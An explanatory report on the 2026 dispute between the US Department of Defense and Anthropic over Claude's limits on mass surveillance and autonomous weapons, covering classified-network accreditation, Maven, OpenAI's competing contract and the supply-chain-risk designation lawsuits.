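# Government use of frontier AI models in national security: phase-outs, exemptions and supplier restrictions

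## How did commercial AI models reach classified military networks?

American defence and intelligence agencies rely on AI models that private companies own and license on their own terms. In 2026 those terms led to an open conflict between the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War) and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon would not let a supplier limit lawful uses, declared the company a risk to its supply chain and ordered Claude out of its systems. By then Claude had been running on classified military networks for more than a year, inside software the armed forces used to plan strikes.

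### Frontier models and classified networks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Claude and its main rivals are large language models, which learn patterns from huge collections of text and can then answer questions, summarise documents, write code and, with access to other software, carry out tasks over many steps. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines. Office workers who use a chatbot send each question over the internet to computers that the supplier controls. Intelligence analysts cannot send secrets that way, so classified use depends on being able to run the model on computers inside the classified network.

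The government keeps classified networks separate from the public internet so that they can carry secret information. The Pentagon's SIPRNet carries material up to the level Secret, and separate networks carry Top Secret material. The Pentagon rates cloud services by "impact level". The Defense Information Systems Agency, which develops the security rules, describes four of these levels in its *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025). Level 2 covers unclassified information that needs no special controls. Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified, and Level 5 covers the part of it that needs extra protection. Level 6 covers classified information up to Secret. Other rules cover missions above Secret. The Pentagon has also used the label Impact Level 7, according to Senator Warren's office in its *Letter to DoD re AI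 contracts* (2026), presumably for that higher tier.

The requirements rise most sharply between Level 5 and Level 6. According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, a cloud company must provide dedicated infrastructure in a building approved for classified work, physical separation from every customer outside the federal government, and a closed environment whose only outside connection is to SIPRNet. Staff who can access the data must also meet extra citizenship rules. The Pentagon therefore cannot use a commercial model on SIPRNet, however good it is, until someone builds such an environment or lends the model's developer an existing one.

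A commercial AI model needs several approvals to run on a classified network. A cloud service starts with FedRAMP, the government-wide security programme. DISA requires FedRAMP's "High" baseline for national security systems and for classified information up to Secret. DISA then checks the service against further Pentagon controls and grants a provisional authorization at a stated impact level, so each military office does not have to repeat the whole review. Before the system can be switched on, the "mission owner", typically a programme manager, must also obtain an authority to operate for the particular application. The supplier needs its own clearance too. Anthropic received its Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California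 in Anthropic's lawsuit over the dispute.

### The chain from supplier to user

On 7 November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced a partnership with Amazon Web Services (AWS) that gave US intelligence and defence agencies access to the Claude 3 and 3.5 models. Anthropic trains and supplies the models. AWS, the cloud host, provides the computing infrastructure and SageMaker, an accredited service for running models. Palantir, a data-analysis company, is the integrator. It builds Claude into its own AI Platform (AIP), which it hosts in an environment already accredited at Level 6. Soldiers and analysts use Claude through Palantir's software and may never deal with Anthropic.

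Palantir's accreditation probably explains much of Anthropic's head start. Claude entered a Secret-level environment through Palantir seven months before it received its own authorisations, FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5, in June 2025. Those authorisations do not cover classified information.

Once a model is on a classified network, its supplier has a small role. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic only provides the model, either to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. Cloud hosts and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before approving it for operations. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests, and it cannot see what military users type. Stored data is also meant to be inaccessible to the supplier. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) requires that mission systems be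 able to encrypt it with keys that only the Pentagon controls, so that if the Pentagon stops using a cloud host, it can make the data unreadable without the host's help.

Anthropic's rules applied to military users through contracts with the companies whose platforms carried Claude into the Pentagon. Those companies agreed to a usage policy, which lists what customers may and may not do with the model. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, referred in March 2026 to terms in Anthropic's existing contract "with our Prime contractor". This arrangement complicates any break between Anthropic and the Pentagon, because an order to remove Claude has to cover those companies' products as well as whatever the Pentagon bought directly.

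### The agreements of 2024 and 2025

The Pentagon's own programme was slower. In August 2023, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks set up Task Force Lima to evaluate generative AI, which produces text, images or code. According to a notice on the website of the Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing, the task force's findings led to 15 areas of use for its successor, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, and the first pilots with frontier models were to cover four of them. Claude reached classified networks separately, as part of a contractor's existing product.

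Anthropic next built Claude Gov, a set of models for this market. According to the court, the Pentagon had been using Claude Gov through partner platforms since March 2025. Anthropic announced it publicly that June. In *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), the company restricted access to customers who work in classified environments. It promised better handling of intelligence documents, relevant languages and cybersecurity data, and said the models "refuse less" when given classified information. Suppliers train commercial models to decline requests that look dangerous, including many that come from legitimate government work. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had the ordinary commercial Claude in 2025, ran into refusals until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. In Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national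 security focus* (2025), a person familiar with Claude Gov said it could operate in Top Secret environments.

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced direct agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million, to develop AI systems that carry out multi-step military and office tasks. DefenseScoop had already reported OpenAI's award from the Pentagon's daily contract list, with completion due in July 2026. Anthropic described its own as a two-year prototype "other transaction agreement", a flexible form of contract that is exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. The Pentagon did not promise to spend the full $200 million on each award. The money was for prototypes, and the awards did not put all four companies' models on classified networks.

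Most Pentagon staff know a different platform, GenAI.mil, a general AI service built by the Rapid Capabilities Cell. The War Department (2025) launched it on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government as its first model. Google Cloud (2025) put the potential users at 3 million civilian and military personnel, who could use it for tasks such as summarising policy handbooks, drawing up compliance checklists and drafting risk assessments for operational planning. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memo to staff also mentioned writing documents and doing research (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined the platform later (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*).

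GenAI.mil, an office tool, launched at Impact Level 5, which cleared it for controlled unclassified information but not for classified information. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to add Claude to it. In those talks the Pentagon first demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The resulting dispute came to threaten a system in use for war planning.

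### What Claude did inside the Maven Smart System

That system was the Maven Smart System, a Palantir-built platform that organises intelligence and targeting data. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, gives the best public description in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The platform grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Palantir became the project's main industry partner after Google withdrew in 2018. The ceiling of Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, when the platform reportedly had more than 20,000 users. CSIS estimates that it now has roughly 80,000, extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months.

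Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into what Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, called one "common operating picture" in remarks quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, computer-vision models (AI that recognises objects in images) scan video and put a yellow box around a possible target. The operator selects it and compares nearby aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The operator then picks one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same interface. Stanley said this work used to take eight or nine systems, and people moved detections between them by hand.

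Claude powered Maven's language tools, which came through Palantir's AIP, but it did not draw the yellow boxes. Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, describes one tool for analysing uploaded documents, another that gives assistants access to an organisation's own information, and a third for building small automated functions without writing code. Maven also has a library of disclosure policy that staff can search with a language model when deciding what intelligence they may share with allies. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections. He said they can also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action.

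How much speed this added is much less certain than headlines suggest. One anonymous official at the same agency gave Manson an estimate that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The best-documented gain comes from Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one from the 2003 Iraq invasion that had more than 2,000. But Claude became available in Palantir's classified environment only in November 2024, so it is very unlikely to explain that gain.

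The war in Iran began the day after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. Maven, with Claude embedded in it, helped the US military strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post report that The News carried in *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran*. This figure should also be read with caution, because it describes the whole platform and doesn't show how much of the work Claude did.

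Palantir's commercial products let customers choose among models from several suppliers, but for a time only one was available on the classified networks. Anthropic stated in its court complaint that Claude was "reportedly" the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company had been the first to put its models there. Both had an interest in making these claims, but Michael, who was on the other side of the dispute and had no such interest, conceded, "We were single-threaded on one vendor."

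Michael said he could not simply turn on a few other models because classified systems are heavily protected, and connecting a model to them takes far more work than putting software on a public cloud. Google, OpenAI and xAI held awards of the same size as Anthropic's, but they apparently had not completed accreditation and integration. Palantir says its software works with any supplier's model, but even if it does, a second model may still need months of work before it is ready for use. The gap began to close during the war. In June 2026 the government disclosed in court filings that a version of Grok had also run inside Maven during operations against Iran.

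### The dispute in 2026

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out most of the dates up to August in its ruling.

- **9 January:** Hegseth orders an any-lawful-use clause, which bars suppliers from adding limits beyond the law, into every Pentagon contract for AI services.
- **24–26 February:** Hegseth gives Anthropic until 27 February to accept; Amodei publicly refuses.
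- **27 February:** Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out period for the Pentagon and some others.
- **3–5 March:** Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk under Section 3252, a defence procurement law; the Pentagon's chief information officer orders removal within 180 days.
- **March–April:** A federal judge in California blocks most of the measures for the time being; an appeals court in Washington leaves a second designation, under the separate procurement law FASCSA, in force.
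- **1 May:** The Pentagon announces agreements with eight other companies for its classified networks.
- **5 June:** Trump issues NSPM-11, a memorandum that sets policy on AI in national security.
- **27 August:** The California court rules the Section 3252 designation unlawful.
- **25 September:** The Washington appeals court upholds the FASCSA designation; one judge dissents, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.
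- **By early October:** The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven.

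## What did the supplier forbid, and why did the Pentagon object?

Anthropic had dropped many of its usual restrictions for military customers before the dispute began. Its commercial usage policy bars applications for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready". The companies that supplied Claude to the Pentagon agreed to a looser version. By January 2026, that version allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. During the GenAI.mil talks, Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

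Both limits predated the dispute. The March ruling in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), describes the military policy in force since March 2025 as "broad restrictions that would have prohibited" both uses. Anthropic therefore seems to have narrowed its rules to two named exceptions during the talks. The Pentagon had worked under the wider rules for most of a year. In its complaint, which Lawfare quotes, Anthropic stressed that the Pentagon "had previously agreed to those same conditions".

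### What the two limits covered

The surveillance limit covered only mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei wrote on 26 February that Anthropic supported "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions", so the military could use Claude to study foreign targets. An inquiry into one American suspected of spying for another country also seems to fall outside the ban. Anthropic never publicly gave a numerical threshold for "mass".

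The weapons limit applied to fully autonomous weapons, which Amodei defined as those that choose and attack targets automatically and "take humans out of the loop entirely". He called partially autonomous weapons, like those in use in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy. The limit covered only Claude, so the Pentagon could still build fully autonomous weapons with other software.

The Pentagon has its own rules for such weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although software may find, track and rank those targets first. The directive also counts "operator-supervised" weapons as autonomous, because they choose targets and fire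 by themselves, even though a person watches and can stop them.

It is unclear whether Anthropic's definition covers supervised weapons. These weapons automate the selection and engagement of targets, but a person who can stop them is not "entirely" out of the loop. Senator Chris Coons (2026), in *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute*, defended the limit as a ban on operations "without a human-enabled off switch". That reading would allow Claude to run a supervised weapon. But the court's phrase, "lethal autonomous warfare", could easily cover one.

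Directive 3000.09 doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The directive requires realistic testing, legal review and a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Some supervised systems are exempt, including those that shoot down weapons aimed at bases and ships. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review for urgent military need.

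That standard does not require a person to approve each strike. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the phrase about human judgment from the 2012 version without clarifying it. A weapon that used Claude to pick and attack targets could therefore be lawful and comply with Pentagon policy but still break Anthropic's terms.

### From the January memo to the announcements of 27 February

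Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary, began exchanging emails and draft contract language on 4 December 2025. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth made the Pentagon's negotiating demand general policy in an AI strategy memo, which committed the department to using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth told the under secretary for acquisition to add standard "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July.

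With the law as the only outer limit, the Pentagon can restrict itself through directives and orders, but it can change these without asking the supplier. In his memo, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how reliably a model follows human intentions). He listed test and evaluation among the areas where the Pentagon had to remove "blockers", and he set up a monthly board with authority to waive requirements that do not come from statute.

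On 15 January Amodei sent Michael a detailed defence of the two limits. He wrote that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and denied "second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found the terms unacceptable. Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies, and discussed the subject in a New York Times interview on 12 February. Michael told reporters that a company could not sell AI to the Pentagon and then refuse to let it "do Department of War things".

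Also in February, Axios reported that the Pentagon had used Claude in the US intervention in Venezuela earlier that year. This use did not necessarily cross either limit, because both allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence and operational planning. But the report raised the question of whether Anthropic would start objecting to particular missions. On 26 February, Amodei wrote that the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations" or tried to limit use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner".

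Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. The fullest account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it in court. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

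Amodei refused two days later, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He called the two threats contradictory, since one implied that Anthropic was a security risk and the other that Claude was essential to national security. The contradiction is weaker than he suggested, because a government could consider a tool essential and its supplier unreliable. Still, it is awkward to threaten in the same meeting both to force a product into military systems and to exclude it as dangerous.

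At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. He accused the company of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. The lawsuits that followed were about whether he had the power to do either. That evening Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that no amount of "intimidation or punishment" would change its position.

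The two sides were much closer in private than in public. Heck described the talks up to 27 February as "cordial and amicable", and Michael did not contest that. Michael and Amodei kept exchanging emails until 4 March. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon was still pursuing a contract after the public announcements and told Anthropic "we are very close here". Their remaining differences over the contract text were therefore probably small, even though neither side had publicly changed its position on the principle.

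### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main objection was that Anthropic was trying, in Hegseth's words, "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Congress makes the laws that bind the military, courts interpret them, and voters can remove the president who gives the orders, but the public has no say in who runs Anthropic. On this view, a supplier that adds its own limits to those in the law inserts itself into the chain of command without a public mandate.

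Supplier restrictions also create practical problems. The military can use a general-purpose model for hundreds of tasks. If every supplier set its own list of forbidden uses, commanders would need to know which list applied to which tool. Someone would also have to decide what "mass" and "fully autonomous" mean in doubtful cases, and a supplier that can end the contract would influence that decision. An officer planning an operation under time pressure has good reason to avoid such a dispute. The Pentagon later added the fear that Anthropic might interfere with Claude remotely, which is a technical question that doesn't depend on the wording of the terms.

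The argument is a strong reason for the Pentagon to choose a different supplier. Everyone in the dispute, including Anthropic, agreed that it could do so, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded in its March ruling. Amodei called that choice "the Department's prerogative".

The word "veto" is harder to defend, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy and could not have stopped an operation by invoking its terms. The limits were contractual promises of a kind governments routinely accept, and an elected administration exercises its authority when it signs a contract.

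But that reply assumes that the Pentagon could easily have said no. Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on its classified networks, which left the Pentagon in a weak negotiating position. If Hegseth had rejected the terms, the military would have had to start removing Claude from Maven just before a war. This makes his complaint about private power over the armed forces more understandable, though most of that power came from the lack of a second supplier rather than from the two limits.

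Anthropic also wrote that, to the best of its knowledge, the limits had "not affected a single government mission to date". That qualification matters because a company that can't see how its model is used would learn of such a problem only if somebody told it. Even if the claim is true, Hegseth could still object on principle to a company setting the limits.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic based its argument about surveillance on a gap in the law. In the emails, Amodei told Michael that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in watching Americans, and that lawmakers had not written today's statutes with such tools in mind. Presumably the reasoning was that following one person's life used to take a team of analysts, and the labor required protected most people, whatever the statutes allowed. A model that can read millions of records removes most of that labor, but the statutes haven't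 changed. Anthropic also had a more technical worry, that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended", so that an official could violate Americans' civil liberties by accident.

The obvious objection is that Congress, not a supplier, should close such a gap. Amodei himself pointed out that members of both parties oppose the government's purchase of Americans' data without a warrant, so Congress knows about the practice and has left it legal. If the only major supplier forbids it by contract, the supplier has settled a question that legislators left open. Anthropic could answer that it was only declining to sell its own product for one purpose. That answer is persuasive as long as the Pentagon can buy a comparable product elsewhere, but it could not yet do so for classified work.

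Anthropic presented its objection to fully autonomous weapons as temporary. Amodei wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. Language models sometimes produce answers their developers did not intend, and the risk grows when a model acts with little or no supervision. An autonomous weapon may act on an error before anyone can correct it, whereas people usually have time to notice a chatbot's wrong answer. Amodei said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

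Anthropic wrote in its complaint, quoted by Common Dreams, that it "has never tested Claude for those uses." It was judging Claude's fitness for such roles from the model's general behaviour. The Pentagon could reasonably reply that Directive 3000.09 already requires realistic testing, and that military testers should decide whether a model is good enough for a weapon. That reply is weaker because Hegseth had put testing on his list of areas to clear of blockers six weeks before the ultimatum. Anthropic's caution is more valuable because the Pentagon had announced that it would accept more risk in exchange for speed.

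Anthropic's third argument is a reply to the charge about the chain of command. Amodei (2026) wrote in early March, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, that the exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". The distinction holds in most cases, because an agency decides to set up a domestic surveillance programme, or to build a weapon around a language model, long before anyone plans a particular mission. But it fails in borderline cases. For example, the commander of a base under attack by a swarm of drones might switch the air defences from firing on approval to firing automatically. That would be an operational decision, and if Claude ran the system, it might also turn the weapon into one that Anthropic forbids.

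Other critics thought the limits did too little. Four organisations told the California court that Anthropic's position overlooked the danger to civilians from semi-autonomous AI, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026). The limits allowed Claude to do almost all targeting work as long as a person made the final choice. In June Bloomberg asked Amodei about the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed about 120 children. He said Anthropic did not know whether Claude was involved, and that if it was, the use would not have crossed the company's red lines.

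### Where "lawful" and "permitted" part ways

To illustrate the surveillance dispute, suppose that a Pentagon office buys a year of phone-location records for a large American city from a commercial data broker, along with the browsing histories of many of the same people. Amodei wrote that current law allows the government to buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. The raw files would run to billions of lines, and a small team of analysts could do little with them beyond looking up a few individuals.

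The office then asks a frontier model to match each phone in the files to a home and a workplace, link it to a browsing history, and list who attended which church, clinic or political meeting. Each record was fairly harmless by itself, and the office bought them all legally. But the model can combine them into what Amodei calls "a comprehensive picture of any person's life", and can do so "automatically and at massive scale".

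If no other law forbids that last step, an any-lawful-use clause permits it but Anthropic's policy does not. The two standards give the same result in many similar cases. Under either one, the office could use Claude to run the same analysis on a foreign city, since Anthropic's limit protects only Americans. It could probably also use Claude to examine the records of one American suspected of passing secrets to another government. The standards differ only on legal work that analyses Americans in bulk.

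Pentagon officials apparently did not think they were asking for mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI, which was negotiating with them at the same time, reported that the Pentagon "considers mass domestic surveillance illegal" and had no plans to use its models for it. The Pentagon may still have refused to write the ban down because of Hegseth's principle that no supplier should set such terms. The two sides may also have meant different things by "surveillance". Officials who use the word for wiretaps and other collection that the law already restricts could sincerely call mass surveillance illegal and still regard analyzing purchased records as ordinary work. A promise to obey the law would then not cover the use that worried Anthropic most.

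### What OpenAI agreed

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, he and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said they had agreed in principle to replace Claude with OpenAI's models. Altman said he too had guarantees against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* recounts that observers suspected OpenAI's safeguards were weaker, or even "completely toothless", because Hegseth had just refused to concede these points to Anthropic.

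OpenAI published some of the contract the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The post lists three red lines: Anthropic's two and a third against high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scoring. But the contract excerpt begins by allowing use "for all lawful purposes", which is the Pentagon's own formula. Most of the limits that follow refer to existing law or Pentagon policy.

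The first version of OpenAI's surveillance clause ruled out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", then added "as consistent with these authorities", meaning the laws and orders listed just before it. The office with the phone records would have had good arguments that data sold openly is not private information and that monitoring within the listed laws is not unconstrained. Anthropic's ban would have stopped the project, but OpenAI's first wording probably would not have.

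After heavy criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added new language on 2 March. It bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans and prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of them, including through the purchase or use of "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". This directly addresses the example, and the office would now have great difficulty defending its project. The new text is in one respect broader than Anthropic's limit because it omits the word "mass" and so, read literally, covers the deliberate monitoring of a single American.

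Under the added clause, an office that bought records to follow foreign visitors, and collected everyone else's along the way, could still say that it had not deliberately tracked Americans. The clause also opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer might read as limiting the ban to what the law already forbids. OpenAI said the Pentagon had also "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the services without a new agreement, but that assurance does not appear in the contract language OpenAI published. The Intercept (2026) called the company's messaging that week "muddled" and said it had raised more questions than it settled.

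The March additions did not change the weapons clause, which says the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The ban applies only where such a requirement exists, a condition Anthropic's limit did not have. It is unclear how often the condition would apply, because Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment but lets some weapons select and attack targets by themselves.

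Pentagon policy can also change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that NSPM-11, the June memorandum, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. OpenAI had already said that its contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so that later changes would not loosen it. The published text only partly supports this. It gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date.

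OpenAI put more weight on how it would deliver its models than on the agreement's wording. It would provide them only through the cloud, run its own safety software on them, and involve engineers with security clearances. The safety software includes classifiers, programs that detect forbidden uses, and OpenAI can update them. The company argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only agreement rules out. That is true of a drone that has lost its radio link, but the argument is less convincing for a larger system, because the software that picks the targets can run in a data centre and send instructions to weapons elsewhere. CSIS argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system.

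OpenAI claimed that its agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". This looks right for technical controls, since Anthropic had only a contractual promise and could not see how the military used Claude. But Anthropic's written limit on weapons was clearly stricter than OpenAI's. Its written limit on surveillance was also stricter until 2 March, after which the two companies' surveillance limits are hard to rank.

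The comparison also weakens the Pentagon's argument about authority. A supplier that runs and updates its own safety software influences daily use more directly than one that has only a written policy. Yet Hegseth accepted that arrangement with OpenAI and called Anthropic's written policy an attempt to seize a veto. He may have cared most that OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" formula, which Anthropic would not accept without its two exceptions.

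### Google and xAI

Google and xAI, the other two companies that won awards in July 2025, do not appear to have published the terms on which the Pentagon uses their models. Hegseth's remark that other suppliers had "never raised" Anthropic's concerns suggests that neither company had asked for similar exceptions by February, but he named no one and was speaking as a negotiator. OpenAI said that "several other frontier labs" generally shared its red lines, but it did not name them either.

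Slightly more is known about xAI. Hegseth announced plans in January to put Grok on classified and unclassified networks, a step that Annett and Giordano discuss as part of the Pentagon's push for rapid adoption. His January memo requires the any-lawful-use clause in every contract for AI services, so both companies have presumably accepted it or will have to when their contracts are revised. It is unknown whether either obtained additions like OpenAI's.

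## Can the government lawfully exclude an AI supplier over its terms of use?

The Pentagon may refuse to buy a model because it dislikes the supplier's terms, and neither side disputed that. The lawsuits challenged the further measures Trump and Hegseth took: a government-wide ban, a formal designation of Anthropic as a danger to military systems, and an order to defence contractors to cut ties with the company. In August a trial court in California struck down the designation Hegseth had made under one procurement law. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the one he had made under another, and that ruling alone is enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems.

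### Simply not buying

An agency that no longer wants a product can let the contract expire, and federal contracts usually allow the agency to end them early for its own convenience. It doesn't have to show that the product is dangerous. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, left this option open in both March and August. Amodei had offered to help with a change of supplier.

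The government argued that its ordinary powers would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Claude had reached classified networks inside Palantir's software, so ending Anthropic's own contract would not have removed Claude from them. Lin answered that the memo behind the designation never mentioned this problem, and that ordinary procurement rules already cover it. After giving a company notice and a chance to respond, an agency can debar it, which excludes it from federal contracts. Other contractors then generally cannot give that company subcontracts worth more than $45,000.

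The rule exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, which might include some versions of Claude, so the government's argument had some merit. But the Pentagon could also have asked Palantir for a version of Maven without Claude and written that requirement into Palantir's next contract.

The Constitution limits even the ordinary power. Courts treat government contractors somewhat like government employees, whose speech the government may restrict when the needs of its work outweigh their right to speak. But the government may not end a contract merely to silence a critic. Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no.

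### The two exclusion laws

Congress wrote Section 3252 in 2010, out of concern that a globalised computer industry had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage a national security system, build malicious functions into it or "otherwise subvert" it, in order to spy on it, disrupt it or degrade it. National security systems include those used for intelligence, military command and weapons. In its 2012 instructions for applying the law, the Pentagon named foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements" as the likely culprits.

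Before using Section 3252, the defence secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The secretary must then explain to congressional committees which lesser measures were considered and why they were rejected. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

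The statute does not require the secretary to warn the company first. Lin thought Congress had left this out because most hostile suppliers would be foreign and would have no right to due process in the United States.

An exclusion under Section 3252 applies to information technology that contractors and subcontractors supply for national security systems. It does not cover other agencies, equipment that a contractor uses incidentally in its work, or a contractor's unrelated business. A company that objects can sue in federal district court.

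FASCSA, the 2018 law, is broader than Section 3252. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report that quotes the September ruling at length, describes the key differences. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may interfere with a product. Both laws' lists of forbidden acts begin with sabotage and malicious functions, but FASCSA's includes the verb "manipulate", which is milder than Section 3252's "subvert". The September ruling depended largely on these two differences.

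FASCSA gives suppliers more protection in one respect, because an agency must normally tell the supplier what it is considering and let it respond before the exclusion takes effect. The agency can postpone this step in urgent cases. It must also consider less intrusive measures. The law firm Jones Walker explains that challenges under FASCSA skip the trial courts and go to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore had to bring two cases, and filed both on 9 March.

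### Hegseth's post and the formal determination

On 27 February Hegseth announced on X that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He said the decision was final and took effect immediately.

The formal determination of 3 March was much narrower. In the Section 3252 letter, which Anthropic received the next day, Hegseth excluded the company's products from national security systems. The government's lawyers later told Lin that this legally barred Anthropic from procurements "involving national security systems", as a contractor or subcontractor. The FASCSA notice applied to the Pentagon's purchases and to the work its contractors do for it. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, described the result in April as a ban on using Anthropic's models on defence contracts.

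Under Hegseth's post, a company that repairs Army trucks and uses Claude to answer emails from civilian customers would have had to give up either Claude or its Army work. It could keep both under the formal determination, as long as it didn't use Claude in its work for the Pentagon.

The government conceded in court that no statute allowed the wider ban. Its lawyers asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California to assume that Hegseth therefore could not have meant what he wrote. Lin refused. Hegseth had never withdrawn the post, and at a March hearing the government had declined to accept an injunction against that part of it. The Pentagon could also enforce the ban informally, by giving no more contracts to companies that ignored it.

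Many companies took the post at face value. Several law firms advised defence contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with questions. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched from Claude to a competitor's model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which is unrelated to the military.

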